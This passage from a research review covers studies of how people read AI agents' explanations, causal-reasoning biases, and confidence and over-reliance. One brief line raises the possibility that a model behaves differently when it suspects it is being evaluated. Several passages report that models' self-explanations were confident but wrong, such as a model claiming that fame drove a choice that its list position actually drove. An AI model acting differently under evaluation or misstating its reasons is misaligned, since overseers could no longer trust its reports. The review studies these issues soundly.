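The 29 percent in Levy and colleagues' study shows that people are poor at predicting which deletion will change the next sentence. They might do better if asked which part of the reasoning the final answer depends on, but testing this would require a new experiment in which the correct answer is based on many runs.

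### Do a model's explanations help people predict it?

Even if people can't follow each step, an explanation might help them predict the model's later outputs. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 student volunteers and GPT-4, a model from 2023. Most of the students used language models frequently, but only two had in-depth knowledge of methods for explaining AI.

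In the first phase, which served as the comparison condition, participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants were explicitly told to predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

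| How the question was altered | Correct before explanation | Correct after explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| All seven | 61.4% | 63.4% |

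Each kind of alteration accounted for 100 predictions, so there were only about 15 more correct answers out of 700 with the explanations. Hong and Roth report no significance test, and practice may have contributed to the gain because the explanations always came second. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

People predicted GPT-4's answers worse than chance when the new question reversed an assumption, even after reading the explanation. The instructions had mentioned expecting the opposite answer as a typical strategy for such questions, and participants may have used it when GPT-4 did not change its answer.

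Participants also wrote down their reasons, which show that explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. For instance, one explanation mentioned government programs that provide free or cheap school lunches, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped little when the new question was nearly the same as the old one, because people could predict the same answer.

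In other cases, a plausible detail led participants to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. The comparison sounded relevant but did not determine GPT-4's answer. Hong and Roth do not report how often each kind of case occurred, so it is unclear how many correct predictions changed to wrong ones because of the explanations.

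Hong and Roth also asked two language models to make predictions, and the explanations seemed to help them far more than they helped people. With GPT-4's explanations, the accuracy of the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rose by an average of 30 points. But the language models could decline to answer, which counted as an error, while people always had to guess. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had guessed at random whenever it declined, it would have gained about 15 points, which is still much more than people gained. On questions that both answered, the language model used for comparison agreed with people only about 60 percent of the time. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human participants in this kind of study.

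### Running the test instead of guessing

People can usually find out whether changing a question would change a model's answer by asking the changed question. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) presents CHIVE, a program that does this systematically. It gives a model thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, and collects 30 responses to each. An investigating model looks for unexpected behavior in the responses, edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, and collects 30 new responses to each version. Another model counts how often the behavior still occurs.

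In one example, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function takes a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of mistake. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Renaming only "max" reduced the error rate to about 17 percent, and renaming only "min" to about 7 percent, so the mistake depended largely on the two names appearing together. Removing the rest of the code made no real difference.

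These experiments avoid several weaknesses of the deletion test. They measure changes in how often something happens, so a near-tie between two words is less likely to look like a cause. For their main evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues also removed cases where trivial changes in phrasing altered the output, such as a story's hero changing from Sarah to Anna. They then had a program redo each described edit, and about 90 percent of the results held up.

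Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test whether explanations improve predictions. All the predictors were language models, so the study provides no direct evidence about lay users. Each predictor saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behavior substantially. The score was the probability of ranking a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.81 from the conversation alone. It did no better with any of three tools that describe Gemma's internal activity. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions worse.

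The tools' output often included both the edited feature and the behavior, but rarely a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues searched one tool's output on 479 claims where the edit changed the behavior, and found an explicit statement of the cause for only three. The predictors still had to infer the cause from the feature and the behavior appearing together, much like the people who looked at highlighted pictures in earlier studies.

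Models' explanations of their own behavior did not help consistently either. Karvonen and colleagues gave such explanations from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to five other models that had to predict the effects of edits. Ordinary explanations did not help. After the two models were trained on CHIVE's findings, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. The detail about dangerous jobs had similarly misled a human reader.

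Models trained on the results of edits can learn to predict their own behavior, but they seem to have no advantage over other models in predicting it. In tests with two small models, each predicted its own behavior no better than the other model predicted it after training on the same data.

Another example shows why running the test can be better than reading the reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, so the show's position had mattered far more than its fame. In its written reasoning, however, the model had described the show as a big hit, and a reader would have had little reason to doubt that explanation.

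A full investigation costs about one to two dollars, and less with a cheaper investigating model. Testing a single suspicion takes only one edit and a batch of responses, and the person testing it doesn't need to understand how the model works. Robots are harder to test this way outside a simulator because few owners would accept the breakage from repeated trials, such as dropped mugs in a test of whether glass is the problem.

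Someone still has to think of the right edit. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a good language model can usually do this within 10 to 100 guesses. They described four puzzling behaviors to two older Claude models without mentioning the causes, which earlier research had found. For every behavior, each model named the cause in its first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. Four behaviors is a small sample, but a language model might suggest the missing plant to a robot's owner who would never have thought of it.

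Some causes are harder to test. For example, a model may behave differently because it suspects it is being evaluated, even if its output never mentions this, and there may be no edit that removes only that suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that CHIVE's written explanations can be partly wrong or omit important causes even when the experiments behind them are sound, so they use only the measured results as ground truth.

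## Which habits of causal reasoning lead people to the wrong feature?

People are good at finding causes in everyday life, and they seem to use much the same methods when they watch an agent. They notice what tends to go together, and they imagine what would have happened otherwise. Both methods can lead them to the wrong feature, often in predictable ways. Most of the evidence comes from experiments about medicines, billiard balls and other people, so most predictions about how people interpret agents are extrapolations. The two main exceptions are studies that compare how people explain the behavior of robots and humans, and studies that test whether explanations of a prediction system change what people believe about the world.

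### What people do well

The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people attribute an effect to whichever possible cause varies with it. Someone who sees a robot drop a mug would ask whether it drops that mug every time, whether it also drops other things, and whether other robots drop the same mug. If this robot always drops the mug but carries everything else, and other robots drop the mug too, the mug is probably the cause. If the robot drops everything and other robots drop nothing, the robot is probably the cause.

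The same comparison works for a single feature. Its usual measure is

Δp = P(outcome | feature present) − P(outcome | feature absent).

People judge real relationships of this kind quite well. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports that they reliably distinguish causes that produce an outcome from causes that prevent it, and are sensitive to how strong the relationship is. But when features always occur together, such as glass and weight if the glass mugs are also the heavy ones, people can't separate them by observation alone, though they can by editing one feature at a time.

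People can also judge the cause of a single event by imagining it without the suspected cause. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) turn this idea into a formula. Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B then rolls through a gate. To decide whether A caused this, an observer mentally removes A and works out where B would have gone. If S is what actually happened, e is the actual outcome and e′ is the imagined one, the observer's causal judgment should rise with

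P(e′ ≠ e | S, A removed).

This is a probability because people are unsure where B would have gone. A physics simulation imitates this uncertainty by adding small random errors to B's direction. In one close case, B went through the gate in 572 of 1,000 simulated runs, so people should be unsure as well.

The team tested the idea on 82 people, who watched 18 clips. In some pairs of clips, the balls moved in exactly the same way, and A knocked B away from the gate. The only difference was the position of a brick, which would have stopped B anyway in one clip and was out of the way in the other. People said that A had prevented B from going through only when the brick was out of the way. Across all the clips, their average causal judgments correlated at 0.95 with their answers about what would have happened without A.

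Eye movements suggest that people do imagine the alternative when they judge causation. *Eye-tracking causality* (Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) analyzed the eye movements of 30 people who watched similar clips, ten for each of three questions. Before the balls collided, people asked to judge causation directed 23 percent of their eye movements toward the path B would have taken without A. The share was 22 percent for people asked what would have happened without A, but 6 percent for people asked only how close B came to the middle of the gate.

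In the 2021 experiment, half the participants first answered questions about what would have happened without ball A. After each answer, they saw the clip replayed without the ball, much like a counterfactual demonstration. Their later causal judgments matched these answers more closely than did the judgments of people who judged causation first (a correlation of 0.99 compared with 0.92). But the evidence that the order mattered is weak, and thinking about the question may have helped as much as seeing the replay.

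Gerstenberg (2024) explains in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* that people need a mental model of how things work to imagine an alternative. They have one for colliding balls, and they could even handle a teleporter in some of the clips because the experimenters had told them what it did. Nobody can tell them the rule behind a learned policy, so they probably fall back on a model they already have, such as the physics of wet glass or how a careful person thinks. This would explain why someone might blame slippery glass for the robot's accident, and why people expected the reversed alcohol app to be sensible.

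### Picking out the unusual condition

When several conditions are needed for an outcome, people tend to name the unusual one as the cause. After a forest fire, they blame the match and don't mention the oxygen. Kahneman and Miller argued in 1986 that people readily imagine the usual alternative to an unusual event but rarely imagine an unusual alternative to a usual one.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, found that this preference reverses when either condition would have been enough. In one of their stories, Billy and Suzy walk into a room and set off a motion detector, which needs two people in some versions and only one in others. Billy either has permission to be there or is breaking a rule. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy had caused the detector to go off. A second experiment replaced broken rules with unlikely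 events. The table gives average ratings for 426 people in the first experiment and 370 in the second, across four stories in each.

| | Normal cause | Abnormal cause |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rule, both causes needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Broken rule, either cause enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Unlikely event, both causes needed | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Unlikely event, either cause enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The reversal is hard to explain as a wish to blame the rule-breaker, since people who wanted to blame Billy would do so in both versions. Icard and colleagues suggest instead that people imagine possibilities in proportion to how normal they are. When they imagine the cause C as absent, they check whether it was necessary. When they imagine it as present, they check whether it would have been sufficient. The strength of the cause is then

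P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

Suppose a robot drops a mug only if the mug is glass and in direct sunlight. Its owner uses glass mugs 90 percent of the time, and the sun reaches the table 10 percent of the time. Each condition is necessary, and each is sufficient only if the other is present. The formula gives sunlight a strength of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and glass a strength of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. We would therefore expect the owner to blame the sun, although changing either feature would have prevented the accident. If glass or sunlight alone were enough to make the robot drop the mug, the strengths would be 0.1 for sunlight and 0.9 for glass, and we would expect the owner to blame the glass.

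Naming the unusual condition is often sensible. The owner can close the blinds more easily than replace most of the mugs, and someone who names the sun may also know that the glass matters. The habit becomes a problem when a researcher asks for "the cause" and treats the answer as a complete list of the features that affect behavior. Asking about each feature separately should reduce this problem. Icard and colleagues did not directly test whether people imagine possibilities in this way, and their stories were not about AI agents.

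### Seeing causes in frequent success

Suppose the robot's owner watches it carry red mugs 40 times and white mugs 10 times, and it succeeds 90 percent of the time with each color. Color makes no difference (Δp = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0), but the owner has seen 36 successes with red mugs and only nine with white ones, and may conclude that the robot is better with red.

People sometimes see a causal link between unrelated events, an error psychologists call illusory causation. Helena Matute and colleagues often study it with a task about a fictional medicine. Participants read about patients one at a time, some of whom took the medicine, and then judge whether it works. The same share of patients recover with and without it, yet people tend to rate it as somewhat effective, especially when most patients recover. Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024), in *On the interchangeability of presentation order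 for cause and effect*, note that a similar error occurs when most patients take the medicine. A reliable robot that usually handles the same few objects would create both conditions.

More experience may not help. In *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2019), one group saw 48 examples and another saw 288, in which the supposed cause and the outcome were both frequent but unrelated. The researchers found moderate evidence that the extra examples made no difference to the illusion that one caused the other. Spreading the examples out, which is closer to how an owner gets to know a household robot, doesn't remove the illusion either. *Causal illusions in the classroom* cites an experiment in which people saw one example a day for 24 days and still overestimated the effect when the outcome was common.

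A few well-timed coincidences can also persuade people that one event caused another. In an experiment Thorstad and Wolff published in 2016, a man at the back of an elevator moved his hands apart each time the doors began to close. The doors reopened all three times because someone outside was pressing the button. Most participants later described the man as controlling the doors, though they were less convinced after they had thought about it. Similarly, someone who gestures just as a robot turns may believe the robot is following the gesture, even though it is responding to an object behind them.

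The size of the illusion depends partly on how researchers measure it. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2023) criticizes scales that run only from "no effect" to "strong effect". Any answer other than zero on such a scale indicates a positive effect, so random errors by people who are unsure raise the average. If the scale also allowed negative effects, those errors could cancel out.

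Some of the illusion may also be reasonable. In *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* (2019), Blanco and Matute taught people to expect either a high or a low rate of recovery. People who expected most patients to recover were less likely to credit a useless medicine than people who expected few to recover. This makes sense, because a recovery is weak evidence for the medicine if the patient would probably have recovered anyway. Telling owners how often a robot normally succeeds might therefore protect them from some false conclusions, though this would need testing with an agent.

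### Blaming character instead of circumstances

People often explain what someone does by what the person is like, even when the situation would explain it. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Harris had about 50 students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 to 70, where higher scores meant more support for Castro. Some students believed the writer had chosen the side, and others believed an instructor had assigned it.

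| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

An assigned side is weak evidence of what the writer believes, so the two estimates in the second row should have been close together. The gap only shrank from about 42 points to 21.

A robot's owner who makes the same mistake might decide that the robot is clumsy and never ask whether it drops mugs only in bright light. The people in Frost and colleagues' study who expected an agent to do equally well in every room may also have made this mistake, or they may have had too little information about the other rooms. The study did not test for the mistake.

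The mistake is subtler with an agent than with an essay writer. The robot's policy is a kind of disposition, and it does help determine what the robot does. The owner's mistake is to describe the policy as a general trait, such as clumsiness, when it is a rule that gives different results for different features.

Psychologists disagree about whether Jones and Harris found an error. Walker, Smith and Vul argued in 2015 that a rational reader should infer something about the writer's views even from an assigned essay, because a situation rarely determines people's behavior completely. A writer who hates Castro might refuse the assignment or do it badly, so a good essay is some evidence of sympathy for him.

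Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies found that, on average, people attribute their own behavior to the situation rather than to character about as much as they do other people's. Textbooks had long taught that people explain their own behavior by the situation and other people's by character. The finding doesn't refute Jones and Harris, who studied only judgments of other people, but it is a reason not to assume that observers always prefer explanations based on character.

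### Giving a robot human reasons

People usually explain deliberate human actions by what the person wanted and believed. In 2019, De Graaf and Malle asked people to explain similar behaviors by a human or a robot, to test whether they explain robots' actions the same way. People used the same basic kinds of explanation for both, including beliefs and goals, but they used some kinds more or less often for robots. When explaining a robot's behavior, people therefore seem to adapt the way they explain human behavior.

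This could easily lead an owner to the wrong feature. If the robot slows down near a glass mug, the owner may say that it knows glass is fragile and wants to be careful. The owner would then think fragility is the important feature and expect the robot to slow down for a china cup as well. But if the robot is responding to reflections, it will treat the cup like any other object and may slow down for a shiny steel pan. De Graaf and Malle compared explanations of robot behavior with explanations of human behavior, not with a known policy, so their results don't show how often such explanations are wrong.

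Describing an agent's goals can also be a good way to predict its behavior. For example, someone who says that a Ms. Pac-Man agent "wants to live" can predict that it will avoid ghosts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. People who talk this way may not mean it literally. Clark and Fischer argued in 2023 that people know a social robot is a machine but treat it as a depiction of a character, like a ventriloquist's dummy.

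Explaining an agent's behavior with human-like reasons is more useful for predicting what it will try to do than for identifying which features it uses. If a participant says a robot "was being careful," an experimenter could ask what the robot would do with a plastic cup that looks like glass. The answer would show whether the participant thinks the robot responds to how the cup looks or to how fragile it is.

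### Stopping at one simple cause

Once people have found one explanation, they often take other possible causes less seriously. Someone who finds a wet lawn may credit the sprinkler, then change their mind on hearing that it rained. Some of this discounting is correct. Suppose the sprinkler runs on half of all nights, it rains on 30 percent of them, and either one is enough to wet the lawn. If the lawn is wet, the chance that the sprinkler ran is 77 percent. Learning that it rained should bring that chance back down to 50 percent, but not to zero.

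This suggests that someone who has seen one edit change an agent's behavior may stop looking for other causes. If replacing glass with ceramic prevents an accident, the owner may decide that lighting is irrelevant, although closing the blinds would also have prevented it. One successful edit is not evidence against a second cause. Experimenters could test for discounting by planting two causes and revealing one before asking about the other.

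People often prefer simple explanations. In experiments published in 2007, Lombrozo described fictional patients with two symptoms. One disease could cause both symptoms, while two other diseases each caused one of them. Participants tended to prefer the single disease unless there was considerable evidence that the patient had the other two. This preference is a reasonable starting point, because if each disease independently affects 1 percent of people, a single disease is 100 times as likely as a particular pair.

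People don't always prefer explanations with fewer causes. Johnson and colleagues found in 2019 that this preference was strong for physical systems but not for social ones. For everyday questions, such as why China's population was rising despite its one-child policy, Zemla and colleagues found in 2017 that people preferred explanations with more causes. People might therefore want one cause for a robot's behavior if they think of it as a machine, and several if they think of it as a person, but neither study tested this.

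A preference for simple rules may also explain why some participants in the experiment with invented animals missed the color bias, though the experiment did not vary how simple the correct explanation was. A similar preference might lead people to list too few features when they correct a robot.

### Answering a different "why"

People sometimes name the wrong feature because they interpret the question differently from the person asking it. When Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he replied that the money was there. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

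The unstated alternative in a "why" question is called a foil. Suppose a robot carries a dirty ceramic mug to the sink and someone asks why. If the foil is the cupboard, the answer is that the mug is dirty. If the foil is the glass mug next to the ceramic one, the answer is that the robot avoids glass. Both answers are true, but an experiment that accepts only one answer would mark the other wrong.

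Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people infer the foil, which is the alternative a questioner has in mind when asking why something happened. In one story, Sally and Frank are in a hot room and Sally opens the window. Someone who asks why might be wondering why Sally did it and not Frank, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. The study had 200 participants and 15 short stories, each with three possible foils. About 50 participants said which foil they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about 50 saw matching options. One group chose what could happen next, another chose what was most similar to the actual event, and the third chose what could have happened instead.

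The choice of foil correlated most strongly with what people thought could have happened instead (0.82), followed by similarity (0.62) and what people expected before they knew the outcome (0.58). Listeners therefore seem to choose an alternative that is plausible given what they now know. The three measures overlapped a lot, so their effects are hard to separate completely. The questioner was fictional, so the study shows how people interpret a question but not whether they interpret it correctly.

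When the person asking about an agent knows more than the person answering, the two could have different alternative actions in mind. An engineer who expected the agent to jump may ask why it turned left. A lay user who didn't know it could jump will probably explain why it turned left rather than right. A counterfactual state avoids this confusion if its caption names the other action. If the caption says only that the agent "would have acted differently", the user still has to guess which action it means.

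An AI assistant that answers users' questions about a robot would also have to infer the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same stories to four language models and compared each model's most frequent choice with people's. Llama-3.1-70B (2024) matched people's choices on 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2 (2025) matched them on ten. Two smaller models from before 2025 matched them on six and five, while random guessing would match five on average. Newer models may do better, but if the question named the foil, the assistant wouldn't have to infer it.

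### Taking the system's cues for real causes

Besides misunderstanding the system, people can draw wrong conclusions about the world from an accurate explanation of it. For example, a program might predict high salaries for people who rent penthouses, because well-paid people can afford them. It would be correct to tell someone that the program would have predicted a higher salary if they had rented a penthouse, but renting one would not increase their salary.

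Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people confuse these two claims. In the first of two experiments, 93 people imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Of the nine features they considered, two were plausible causes of a higher salary (having an advanced degree and working in a particular sector). Others were probably irrelevant (owning an office plant or a smart watch) or more likely to result from a higher salary than to cause it (owning expensive clothes or a penthouse).

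The 30 people in the control group heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system had used these features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also read a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The experimenters had made up both the system and the explanations.

Everyone then answered two main questions about each feature on a scale from 0 to 100. The first was whether people with that feature would tend to earn more, which measured how well participants thought it predicted salary. The second was whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the feature to try to raise his salary, which measured whether they thought it caused higher pay. They also rated their confidence in their first answer.

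People who read the counterfactuals recommended the features more strongly than people who saw only the prediction (p < 0.001) and people in the control group (p < 0.001). The prediction alone did not significantly change the recommendations (p = 0.74). But it made people think the features were better predictors of salary (p = 0.03), and adding the counterfactuals did not significantly strengthen this belief (p = 0.36). The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed what people thought would raise Tom's salary, without much changing what they thought predicted a high salary.

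The effect was not statistically significant for the two plausible causes, an advanced degree and sector of work (p = 0.12). People in the control group already recommended these strongly, so there was little room for an increase. The effect was clear for the other seven features combined (p < 0.001).

The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first but showed half of each group a warning, which made six groups of 44 to 46 people. In the warning, people who read the counterfactuals were told that AI systems learn correlations, that a feature correlated with a high salary need not cause one, and that the explanations were about these correlations too. The other warned groups saw shorter versions.

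Without the warning, the counterfactuals again led to stronger recommendations than the prediction alone, and again did not significantly change how well people thought the features predicted salary (p = 0.31). Unlike in the first experiment, the prediction alone also led to stronger recommendations than no mention of AI (p = 0.02). People's confidence had tended to fall across the three groups in the first experiment, but it did not in this one.

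The warning reduced the recommendations of people who had read the counterfactuals (p = 0.01). Their recommendations then did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction. The warning had no other significant effect. Some influence of the counterfactuals may have remained, since a study of this size could miss a small effect.

The p-values probably overstate the evidence. Each of the 93 people in Tešić and Hahn's first experiment gave nine recommendations, but the reported effect size of 0.03 fits an analysis that treated all 837 as if they came from different people. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so these recommendations provide less independent information than 837 from different people would. The main effect is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments. The evidence that the warning helps comes from a single comparison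 between groups of 46 and 44 people and needs replication.

The experiments also don't show that the counterfactual wording caused the effect, because only the people who read the counterfactuals learned that each feature raised the prediction. A plain statement that the system gives higher predictions to people with office plants might have had the same effect. Giving another group that statement could have settled the question.

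Explanations may change beliefs about the world mainly where people have no strong belief to begin with. Tešić and Hahn similarly expect a larger effect in unfamiliar domains. This could explain why the results differ from those for the reversed alcohol app, where people mostly held on to what they already believed. Those participants knew that drinking less doesn't put anyone over the limit, whereas few people have firm views on office plants and salaries.

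No one in these experiments watched an agent, but a robot's owner could make the same mistake. Suppose the owner correctly learns that the robot would have held on to the glass mug if it had been ceramic. The owner may conclude that glass is too slippery for any robot to hold. The owner would then think material ought to matter and see no reason to tell the robot to ignore it. A warning could say that the robot has learned to treat glass differently and may have no good reason to.

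## Do people know when they have misread an agent?

People are often nearly as confident when they misread an agent as when they read it correctly. A robot's owner can't check their reading against a correct answer, so they have to decide whether to investigate further based on how well they think they understand the robot. Researchers who collect lay judgments have a related problem, because asking people how sure they are would be the easiest way to filter out bad answers.

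"Trust" can mean three things here. If the owner feels sure that glass caused the accident, they have confidence in their own answer. If they find the explanation clear and helpful, they are satisfied with it. If they let the robot carry the good crystal, they are relying on the robot. Someone who correctly works out that the robot drops glass should be confident and satisfied, but should not rely on the robot to carry glass.

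Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured satisfaction, trust and reliance separately. Their 286 participants answered questions about short stories with advice from a simulated assistant, which was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. One group got advice alone, and seven groups each got a different kind of explanation. One kind, the counterfactual, described how the story would have to change for the assistant to give its second choice. People who read counterfactuals scored the assistant at 177 out of 210 on a questionnaire about how explainable it was, compared with 158 for people who got no explanation (p = 0.012). But no kind of explanation significantly changed people's trust, their accuracy, or how often they accepted right or wrong advice. With about 36 people per group, the study could have missed moderate effects. The assistant also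 appeared to be a different one for each question, so people had little chance to learn how far to trust it.

Explanations can also raise trust without raising satisfaction. In Winikoff's study of the pancake robot and the rescue drone, contrastive explanations led to higher trust than full ones, but people did not consistently prefer them.

### Confident answers about Ms. Pac-Man

The goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues (2025) gives the most detailed data on confidence. Its 100 participants had to say which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, none of them counterfactual, and rated their confidence in every answer. One explanation was a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training, and another was a chart and text showing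 the agent's predicted rewards over the next 40 steps. The other two explained only the next action, one in a sentence and the other with a heat map of the objects that most influenced it.

The table combines the two lowest of the five confidence levels into one group and the two highest into another. People rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal.

| | Correct overall | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident | Rated understanding |
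|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 38% | 49% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 35% | 33% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence about next action | 28.7% | 33% | 29% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 18% | 25% | 24% | 3.23 |

Confidence rose with accuracy when people answered from the video, but fell with it when they answered from the sentence. The fall could easily be due to chance, since it compares 17 correct answers out of 51 with 61 out of 220. It is safer to conclude that confidence was not a useful guide to whether answers based on the sentence were correct, although people felt confident about more than half of them.

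Ratings of understanding were no better a guide to accuracy. People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although they were 24 points less accurate with the sentence. They rated the expected rewards lowest, but these led to the second-highest accuracy. A sentence about the agent's next move is easy to understand, and people may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the agent's goal. The reward chart was harder to read but contained more information about the goal.

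The heat maps seem to have misled people consistently, since the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, when the agent was trying to lose a life, 37 of 100 answers gave its goal as eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on different objects for a given goal than people would. If so, someone who asks what a human player would want with a highlighted object can reach a wrong answer that feels well supported.

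Towers and colleagues also suspected that people were reluctant to believe an agent wanted to lose. When shown the sentence about the next action, participants chose "lose a life" 86 times, though it was correct 100 times. This is weak evidence, because evenly spread guesses would often fall 14 short. Participants chose the sensible goal of eating energy pills and ghosts only 59 times. When the reward chart showed negative numbers, which only the losing agent expected, about half the answers for that agent were correct. People may find self-destructive goals unlikely, but many accept one when the evidence is clear.

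These agents learned with a method from 2015 and sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly, which may have made them harder to interpret. The results therefore don't show how well people would judge a more capable agent. But people would not necessarily get better information about when they had misread such an agent.

### Why understanding can feel deeper than it is

One likely reason for this overconfidence is what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, write a step-by-step account of how they worked, and then rate their understanding again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had revealed gaps they had not noticed. The drop was smaller for knowledge of facts or procedures,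 where people can more easily tell whether they know the answer.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people confuse seeing a device's parts with knowing how the parts work together. A counterfactual demonstration could cause the same confusion. An owner might see their robot drop a glass mug but deliver a ceramic one safely, and feel that they know why. Asking them what the robot would do with a clear plastic cup may reveal that they don't know whether it responds to weight, transparency or something else.

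In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion in 40 people without technical training, in supervised sessions, and 107 crowd workers online. The explanations showed how much each feature had raised or lowered individual predictions, and participants had to work out from them how the AI system behaved in general. Participants rated their understanding lower after the researchers examined it. However, the explanations were not counterfactuals, and the system made predictions instead of acting in sequence. The drop in ratings also doesn't prove that the first ratings were too high, since difficult questions can make even knowledgeable people doubt themselves. Showing that would require comparing the ratings with correct answers, as in the Ms. Pac-Man study.

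Gajcin and Dusparic cite earlier work on systems that make single predictions, in which counterfactuals also increased people's false confidence. In their own highway study, people found the counterfactuals more useful but were no better at correcting failures. If the illusion causes the false confidence, asking people to predict a few new cases before they rate their confidence should lower the ratings. That would be useful only if people who were wrong lowered their ratings more than people who were right.

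### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance usually means agreeing with a system when it is wrong. But someone who would have made the same mistake alone has not necessarily been influenced by the advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe a measure that takes this into account. People answer alone, see the advice, and answer again. Among the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the measure is

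self-reliance = (cases where the person kept the right answer) / (all such cases).

A good explanation should help people reject wrong advice without making them reject correct advice. In an experiment with 274 participants, people who received explanations with examples relied on wrong advice more than people who received advice without explanations, even though the explanations with examples seemed to make the system easier to interpret. The examples were not specifically counterfactuals.

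Experiments have found that counterfactuals can either reduce or increase over-reliance. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports the largest reduction. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors exercising and judged the quality of their movements. They gave a first answer, then saw an AI system's score and could change their answer. In one condition, the system highlighted the three features that had mattered most to its score. In the other, it also described changes to those features that would have altered the score. Each participant made eight judgments in each condition, and the system was wrong in five of the eight.

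With counterfactuals, laypeople agreed with wrong scores 28 fewer times out of 50. They agreed with correct scores less often too, but only by 4 out of 30, so they were not rejecting everything. Across all participants, the average trust rating fell from 74 to 45 out of 100, much closer to the system's accuracy of 37.5 percent. Laypeople took longer with counterfactuals, about 80 seconds per decision instead of 63, and participants reported more effort and frustration.

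The size of the benefit is doubtful, though. Wrong AI scores lowered laypeople's performance by 18 points out of 100 when they saw only highlighted features, and by 14 points when they also saw counterfactuals. A difference of four points is hard to reconcile with 28 fewer errors in 50 decisions, unless people's first answers were already much better in the counterfactual condition. That could happen if the counterfactual condition used different, easier videos. The study was also very small and had no condition in which people saw the AI's scores without an explanation.

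van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found the opposite effect with a system that gave advice on managing diabetes. They tested contrastive explanations in the form of rules and of examples. Both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. The rules improved understanding slightly, but neither kind led to better decisions than no explanation. Celar and Byrne's participants likewise became more willing to drive after reading counterfactuals, including when they were over the limit.

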